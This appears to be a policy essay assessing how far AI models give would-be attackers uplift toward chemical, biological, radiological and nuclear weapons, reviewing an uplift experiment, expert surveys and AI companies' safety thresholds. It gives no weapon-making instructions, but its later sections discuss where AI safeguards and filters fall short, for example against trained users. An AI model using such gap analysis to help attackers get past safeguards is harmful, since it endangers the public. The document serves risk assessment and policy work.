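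A more serious problem is that a low historical success rate is evidence of an obstacle. Past radiological plotters included organised groups, and something stopped nearly all of them, quite possibly a lack of access to a strong radioactive source. When experts rate a novice with $7,500 as three times as likely to succeed as past plotters, AI might have made the plan unusually good, or the experts might have underestimated the obstacle. The threshold can't distinguish between these explanations because it applies only to plans made with AI. If experts had also given the search-engine plans a 20% chance of success, those plans would have passed the threshold too.

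The casualty estimates give another reason to suspect that the experts overestimated the plans' chances of success. The experts gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of delivery and an 11% chance of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every attack that went ahead would harm 100 people. In the historical data, only 11 of 214 chemical attacks did. The goal of the radiological plans was to expose 100 people to dangerous radiation, which differs slightly from the historical casualty threshold.

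The two panels also disagreed about where the difficulty lay:

| Average estimated chance of delivery | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Security specialists | 23% | 25% | 25% | 14% |

The security specialists saw almost no difference between the three weapons that the lone attacker might use. On their estimates alone, biology would have missed its threshold by one percentage point. Nearly all of the radiological lead came from the scientists' estimates, which fits the view that a radiological weapon involves fewer difficult technical steps.

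Taking the lower of the two averages uses the weakest-link model. If the panels were judging separate obstacles, the chain model would be more suitable, and the radiological chance would be 0.23 × 0.25, or about 5.8%, just below the 7% threshold. But the researchers asked both panels to judge the whole plan, so multiplying would probably count some obstacles twice. Whether the radiological plans pass this criterion still depends partly on how one combines the two panels' judgments.

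### What the experiment could not measure

A study can find no material uplift even when AI helped. Suppose experts scored each plan on 20 measures, and the scores had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. With 45 people using AI and 92 working without it, as in the chemical test, AI would have to add about 14 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Under these assumptions, the study could easily have missed a gain of ten points, which would have counted as material.

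The model may also have refused some requests. Krishna and colleagues credit Amazon's existing safety systems for the results in chemistry, biology and nuclear weapons, but Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the model refused. They also mention internet access only for the people without the model. If the people with the model had no search engine, the study compared AI alone with the internet alone, whereas a real attacker would use both. Either problem would make AI look less helpful than it is.

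Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades measure only the quality of what was written, and the biology trials showed how much can go wrong between good advice and practical success. The graders also scored each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. A radiological plan could therefore gain marks for sound science in its later stages even if the attacker could never have obtained a radioactive source. The scientific and technical parts of the plans improved, which suggests that AI improves a novice's knowledge, but not that it removes the constraint on materials.

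The nuclear result is even narrower, because it concerns only smuggling. All participants also received their weapon and target in advance, so the study did not test whether AI helps people choose them. The nuclear security experts consulted in Vienna expected help with choosing a target to be one of AI's main contributions.

Differences between participants may also have affected the comparison between weapons. Some of the radiological participants were studying physics, while the nuclear participants didn't need a science background. People who are used to technical material may get more out of a chatbot, so comparing each group with similar people who lacked AI doesn't solve this problem.

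The researchers deliberately excluded anyone with more training. They argue that such people already know enough to plan or carry out an attack, and that safety rules focus on whether AI enables people who otherwise couldn't. The second argument is fair, but the first assumes too much, since a chemistry graduate may know a lot about reactions and nothing about weapons. Because the study left out trained people, it can't show which tier gains most from AI, only how the benefit to people with little training varies with the weapon.

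### What experts expected

Bajema and Zarka looked at a much wider range of attackers. Their year-long study was paid for by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that deals with weapons of mass destruction. They interviewed specialists, ran a survey of about 150 questions and then held a workshop on how the risks might develop over the next five to ten years. Most of the core survey questions got 20 to 42 responses on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

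Their main conclusion was that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It speeds up people who could already do much of the work but doesn't bring everyone else up to their level.

Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help less as a project moves from research towards a finished weapon, because AI models are most useful where they have many good examples to learn from. Published biology and chemistry provide plenty of examples for the early research, but there is hardly any public data on turning an organism into a weapon, because this work has few legitimate uses. Governments also keep the details of nuclear weapons secret.

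| Weapon | Who they expect to gain most | What still limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Scientists without weapons knowledge; state programmes designing new agents | Laboratory skill and the unpredictability of living things |
| Chemical | People with some background in chemistry; buyers trying to avoid export controls | Practical experience and safe handling |
| Nuclear | States new to the field, more than established nuclear powers | Fissile material and secret design data |

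These judgements mostly match what the weapons' different constraints would suggest. The experts added that states without access to classified data would get only limited help with weapon design, so newcomers would not all benefit equally.

Bajema and Zarka write in the main text that states with strong technical expertise and resources gain most from AI, but their appendix gives the greatest biological and chemical gains to mid-level scientists. Both could be right if these states gain most in total and mid-level scientists gain most relative to where they started, but the paper doesn't make that distinction.

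The paper also reports that "most" respondents or "a majority" held a view without giving percentages, so readers can't tell a narrow majority from near unanimity. Different people answered the questions on different weapons, and the workshop shaped some of the conclusions about who gains. The study is therefore best seen as a summary of informed opinion, not a measurement. Such opinion can be wrong: forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the biology trial.

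For all three weapons, the experts considered disinformation and help with operational planning the most mature and immediate risks. Experiments on weapon-making don't test either one. False reports about a disease outbreak, which take no laboratory skill to produce, could spread panic and make it harder for health officials to respond, so a small attack could do harm beyond the casualties it causes directly.

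A newer survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, suggests that many specialists worry about biology in particular. It collected answers from 111 national security professionals between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to misuse biological research, compared with 41% for chemistry. A third thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years.

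According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), only 25 experts answered the chemical and biological questions, so the gap between 64% and 41% represents about six people. The experts also disagreed about whether small groups or states were the main threat. The nuclear questions mostly concerned AI in military command systems and deterrence, not who might build a bomb. The published results include no separate findings on radiological weapons.

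So neither survey provides evidence about radiological weapons, the only type for which the experiment found material uplift. Experts may consider these weapons less dangerous, which is defensible because a radiological attack would probably kill fewer people than a successful biological or nuclear one. But without expert estimates for all four types, nobody can check whether the experiment's result would have surprised experts.

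### Do the two studies agree?

The two studies agree where they cover the same weapons and the same sort of attacker. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, AI helped novices with radiological weapons but gave them no material uplift in chemistry or biology. Bajema and Zarka, drawing on expert judgment, concluded that novices gain little, but the experts were not discussing radiological weapons.

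The nuclear findings are compatible too. The experiment tested a smuggling scenario, and the experts expected non-state attackers to gain mainly from better reconnaissance. They expected a larger effect for governments trying to make their own fissile material, which no participant in the experiment had to do.

This agreement is weaker support than it may appear because the studies overlap so little. The experts' most useful claim is that people with some training gain most in chemistry and biology. Gupta and colleagues excluded those people, so their results do not test that claim.

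The experts expected AI to be especially useful for operational planning, but the clearest gain in the experiment was in the science of the radiological plans. This may be because the targets were fixed, which left participants with fewer planning decisions to make. The radiological result also doesn't fit very well with the view of AI as an accelerator, because AI improved the work of people with little training. AI may have acted as an equaliser in the written plans because the science is relatively simple.

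### How newer models could change the results

Both studies are about older AI. Bajema and Zarka dated their paper September 2025 and gathered the opinions during the preceding year, but the paper did not come out until January 29, 2026. If Amazon's model was Nova 2.0 Lite, the experiment was over by January 2026.

The biological result is probably the most out of date. The model gave relatively little expert-level instruction in biology, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' laboratory advice had become more accurate by 2026. In chemistry, experts already rated most of the instruction highly, so better explanations can add less. The nuclear plans also scored low for instruction, but a smuggler with excellent advice would still face guards and border checks.

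The experts' views about physical obstacles should stay accurate longer than their views about the information models can provide. They thought unreliable answers made AI less useful to beginners, but this problem shrinks as models improve.

Repeating the experiment with a current model would be useful, especially if it included trained individuals and gave some participants a second session without AI. It would also need a different comparison group. Gupta and colleagues compared their model with a traditional search engine, but a novice who can't use one company's model can now use another's. A new model might add very little to what those other models already offer, even if novices could do far more with AI than they could a few years earlier.

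## Do safety rules for AI name the right attackers for each weapon?

Amazon promises extra safeguards for any model that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Other leading AI companies have made similar promises. Each company sets a threshold, defined by a kind of attacker and an amount of help, and adds protections once a model reaches it. The protections usually include filters that block dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model. If a company names the wrong attacker, it may add them only after the model has started helping a different kind of attacker.

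### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) each have two thresholds for weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one mainly for new ones. The table also covers Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework.

| Company and version | Weapon types | Attacker named | Help that triggers safeguards |
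|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026, lower | Chemical, biological | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, July 2026, higher | Chemical, biological | A well-resourced team | The model replaces a world-leading specialist in developing a new weapon |
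| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Chemical, biological | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create a known threat |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Chemical, biological | An expert, or nobody at all | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a threat without human help |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | All four | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
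| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical, biological | People with low or moderate skill for known weapons, highly skilled people for new ones | Significant help towards a catastrophic outcome |
| Amazon, February 2025 | All four | A non-expert | Expert-level interactive teaching that gives material uplift |

Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon may not match their latest wording. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions between February and July 2026.

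OpenAI was still using its two levels in late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for High and Critical biological capabilities, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models rate High for biology and chemistry. But a new framework is coming. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the current one in August because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. The immediate concern was cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announces no change to the weapon thresholds.

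The word "novice" is misleading here, because OpenAI's novice has some relevant technical background and Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree. Both know more than a novice as this reference uses the word, and some people who fit these descriptions would count as trained individuals.

Anthropic's higher threshold also covers less than it appears to. It nominally includes new chemical weapons, but Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, and a chemical weapon seems unlikely to do that much harm. A government could use AI to design a nerve agent that other countries can't identify, and the model might still fall below the threshold.

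None of these descriptions gives a number for how much help matters. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, notes that a model might reach the High level by enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, that would mean anywhere from one success to 10,000.

The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, at least for known weapons. Anthropic's example of a baseline for new weapons is a world with AI models no better than those of 2023. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, which could now include rival chatbots.

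The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the model before it. After five models, the attacker is 3.7 times as likely to succeed, even though no single release looks alarming compared with the previous one. A company that compares each model with the latest alternatives might miss this rise, but a company with a fixed baseline would notice it.

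### Why biology and chemistry come first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) put all four weapon types in one category. A model reached the High level if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a threat of any of these types. But OpenAI still wrote that such a model would require drastic action especially for biological and chemical weapons, because their materials are easier to get.

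In April 2025 OpenAI split the category. It kept thresholds for biological and chemical weapons but made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", which means it studies the risk without setting a threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes research categories as areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for closer tracking. To qualify for that tracking, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and impossible to bring about with older tools, and its harm has to be immediate or irreversible.

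OpenAI did not specify which criteria nuclear weapons failed. It said that building one takes extensive, classified expertise, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the October 2024 version, describes safeguards for all four types, but the July 2026 thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still filters conversations about nuclear weapons, though. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an otherwise hostile review, does not object to the narrower focus and calls biology by far the biggest of the four threats.

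OpenAI's reasoning is good for nuclear weapons but much weaker for radiological weapons, which need only basic skills and no fissile material or secret design. OpenAI mainly argues that nuclear weapons would probably do far more harm. That difference could justify giving radiological weapons a lower priority, since OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a dirty bomb would rarely do either. But the difference doesn't make AI's help with radiological weapons harder to measure, and Amazon's researchers have already measured some of that help.

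OpenAI also puts biology before chemistry. It uses biological tests to judge whether a model has reached either level for both biological and chemical weapons, on the grounds that a biological attack could be worse. But in Amazon's study, experts thought the chemical instruction was much better than the biological instruction, so a model could teach chemistry well long before it did well on a biology test. That probably matters little while precursor controls stop most attackers, but a biology test would not reveal that a model had learned to find ways around those controls.

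### What the law covers

Two sets of rules now require or encourage large developers to assess these risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 is a binding law that took effect in January 2026.

The EU code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents as a single risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both sets of rules, closely follows the code's definition. Under that definition, a model contributes to the risk if, for example, it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could achieve, at any step from design to use. Lowering barriers resembles what Bajema and Zarka call uplift, and increasing impact resembles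 what they call raising the ceiling. The definition can therefore cover all four tiers of attacker, though it names none of them.

SB 53 concerns incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. One way is to give expert-level help in creating or releasing any of the four types of weapon. "Expert-level" describes the help, not the person who receives it. The law excludes information that people can find in much the same form without an AI model, so it includes a rough version of uplift.

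Neither set of rules distinguishes between the weapon types or sets a threshold for each. Companies do that themselves. OpenAI (2026) describes its governance framework as applying parts of the Preparedness Framework to its legal duties. The governance framework has one set of three levels for all four weapon types, but the upper two levels mention only biological and chemical threats. A model that was extremely helpful with dirty bombs could not rise above the lowest level on that basis.

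This could matter in California, because a dirty bomb that closed a business district might easily do more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI promises to keep working on nuclear and radiological risks, but for now the law covers radiological attacks that the company's levels don't.

### Would a novice threshold catch the right people?

A safety threshold that covers attackers with basic training suits a weapon whose main obstacles are knowledge and teachable skill. Biological weapons come closest to this description, so the lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI suit them fairly well.

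Someone with more training who wants to make a known weapon does not fit neatly into these rules. In 2023, a model reached OpenAI's Medium level if it gave experts meaningfully better help with a known threat, though OpenAI could still release the model. The 2025 framework has no Medium level. In the 2026 governance framework, a model that "lowers barriers to experts" belongs in the lowest level, together with models that are hardly better than a search engine. The top level covers help to experts only when they are developing something new.

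In 2023, OpenAI justified focusing on novices by saying that experts already have expertise and a reputation. Experts could act without the model, and they have a career to lose. A model would newly enable novices, and there are many more of them. A company can also reply that its threshold decides when protections begin, not whom they cover, since a filter introduced because of novices will also block a virologist.

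That last reply is the best, and it means the main drawback of a novice threshold is that safeguards start late. Trained people can catch a model's mistakes, so models probably become useful to them first. Those people could then use a model for some time before it became reliable enough to help a beginner and trigger the safeguards.

This period is over for the leading models at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies treat them as having passed the lower threshold. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to a 2025 product even though, as its safety report *ChatGPT agent* acknowledges, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm. The delay still matters at companies whose models haven't reached their thresholds. It matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

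The argument that experts can act without AI is less convincing, because someone can be an expert in a science without being an expert in a weapon. If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax letters, the sender was an anthrax specialist who did not need AI, but Aum Shinrikyo's trained virologist struggled to work with bacteria.

Filters are also less effective against trained people, whose questions look like ordinary research. Checking who is asking may help more. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its filters, and OpenAI lists trust-based access among its possible safeguards. Such checks could stop a trained individual working alone, who has nobody to vouch for them as a university can for its staff. Insiders and government laboratories would still get through, because they look trustworthy.

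A novice threshold works poorly for weapons limited by materials. If a company takes "reliably produce and deploy" literally, its model will almost never reach the threshold for a novice who wants a nuclear weapon. None of the thresholds in the table singles out people who already have access to materials, such as hospital staff who work with radioactive sources.

The thresholds also largely don't cover the new state programmes that could gain most from AI in the nuclear field. OpenAI's research category comes close to covering them, since it includes help that speeds up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, without detection, which could apply to a government's secret programme as well as a theft. But OpenAI hasn't specified how capable a model must be to reach this category. It has said only that it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

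Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as energy and weapons development. For models that reach it, Anthropic recommends protections that would work even against users backed by the most powerful states. This rule would fit a nuclear programme well, but for now Anthropic's tests for this threshold cover only whether its models can speed up AI research.

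### Which controls do most for which weapon?

A filter protects only the model it is built into. Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what competitors do, because companies with weaker protections could determine how fast AI develops. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic will still keep its existing chemical and biological protections whatever other companies do.

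OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. A chemical supplier that checks its customers can still stop an attacker, no matter which model the attacker used.

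This table compares the two kinds of protection for the invented novices from the first section. In it, perfect AI safeguards mean that the attacker gets no help from any AI model, and better material controls halve the attacker's chance of getting materials.

| Novice's weapon (invented numbers) | Chance of success with AI | Reduction from perfect AI safeguards | Reduction from halving access to materials | Share of attackers that AI safeguards must stop to match it |
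|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1.62% | 26% | 50% | Not possible |
| Biological | 3% | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| Radiological | 2.7% | 54% | 50% | 93% |
| Nuclear | 8 in a million | 88% | 50% | 57% |

Even perfect AI safeguards would prevent fewer successful attacks by chemical novices than halving access to materials would, because most of the knowledge was available before AI. For biological novices, AI safeguards prevent more attacks than halving access does if they stop at least two thirds of attackers from getting help. The safeguards also look effective in the nuclear row, but there they could prevent at most seven successes in a million attempts.

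Based on the same numbers, it makes sense to use both AI safeguards and limits on access to materials. Safeguards that stopped two thirds of biological novices from getting help would cut the average chance of success from 3% to 1.5%. Halving access to materials as well would cut it to 0.75%, the same as before AI.

Halving access is harder for some weapons than for others. Governments already guard most fissile material closely, so reducing access further may be difficult. But protecting it works better against terrorists than any other control on any weapon, because a group without fissile material can't build a nuclear weapon. Governments have to rely on inspections, export controls and pressure against states that can make their own fissile material.

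Precursor controls are most useful against nerve agents, while security at industrial sites matters more for chemicals such as chlorine that are dangerous as sold. For radiological weapons, the best measures are to secure radioactive sources or replace them, but many countries still have no security requirements for these sources.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the most useful new material control in biology, but it has the most limited reach of the four. It stops only attackers who need to order DNA, not those who can get an organism from nature or a laboratory. Preventing biological attacks therefore depends more on AI safeguards, which is a better reason for companies to concentrate on biology than the difficulty of testing the alternatives.

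AI companies can also help protect controls on materials. A model that coaches someone to deceive a supplier, avoid chemicals on a watch list or plan a theft weakens the controls that would otherwise have stopped them. Filters that screen only for dangerous science could miss all three kinds of help.

Material controls also need governments and thousands of suppliers to cooperate, and one careless country can undermine the controls of the others. An AI company can change its filter much faster than governments can agree on a new list of chemicals, so AI safeguards are useful even where material controls would eventually do more.

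### One threshold or several?

Separate thresholds for each weapon and attacker would be harder to manage than a single threshold. Four weapon types and four tiers of attacker make 16 combinations, and a laboratory trial of one combination can take eight weeks. Companies can't test some combinations because the necessary information is secret. With so many results, a company could also draw attention to the reassuring ones, and a regulator would have trouble checking them all. One threshold for all four weapon types is easier to understand and less likely to leave out a weapon by mistake.

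These are good reasons to define the risk once in law, as the EU and California do. They are less persuasive for testing, because a company with one threshold still needs different tests for different weapons and then has to decide what a mixed result means. Amazon's single verdict, that its model was below the threshold, is simple but leaves out the radiological result, which was its researchers' most useful finding.

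Companies could do better by starting with one attacker for each weapon, without running 16 tests. Each attacker would be someone stopped by an obstacle that AI might remove. For biology, this could be a person with scientific training but no experience with the organism. For chemistry, it could be a chemist looking for a way around precursor controls. The radiological test could involve an insider planning to take a radioactive source. For nuclear weapons, government specialists could judge whether a model would help a new programme that is short of engineers. In all four cases, a regulator could still ask whether the attacker can now get past the obstacle.
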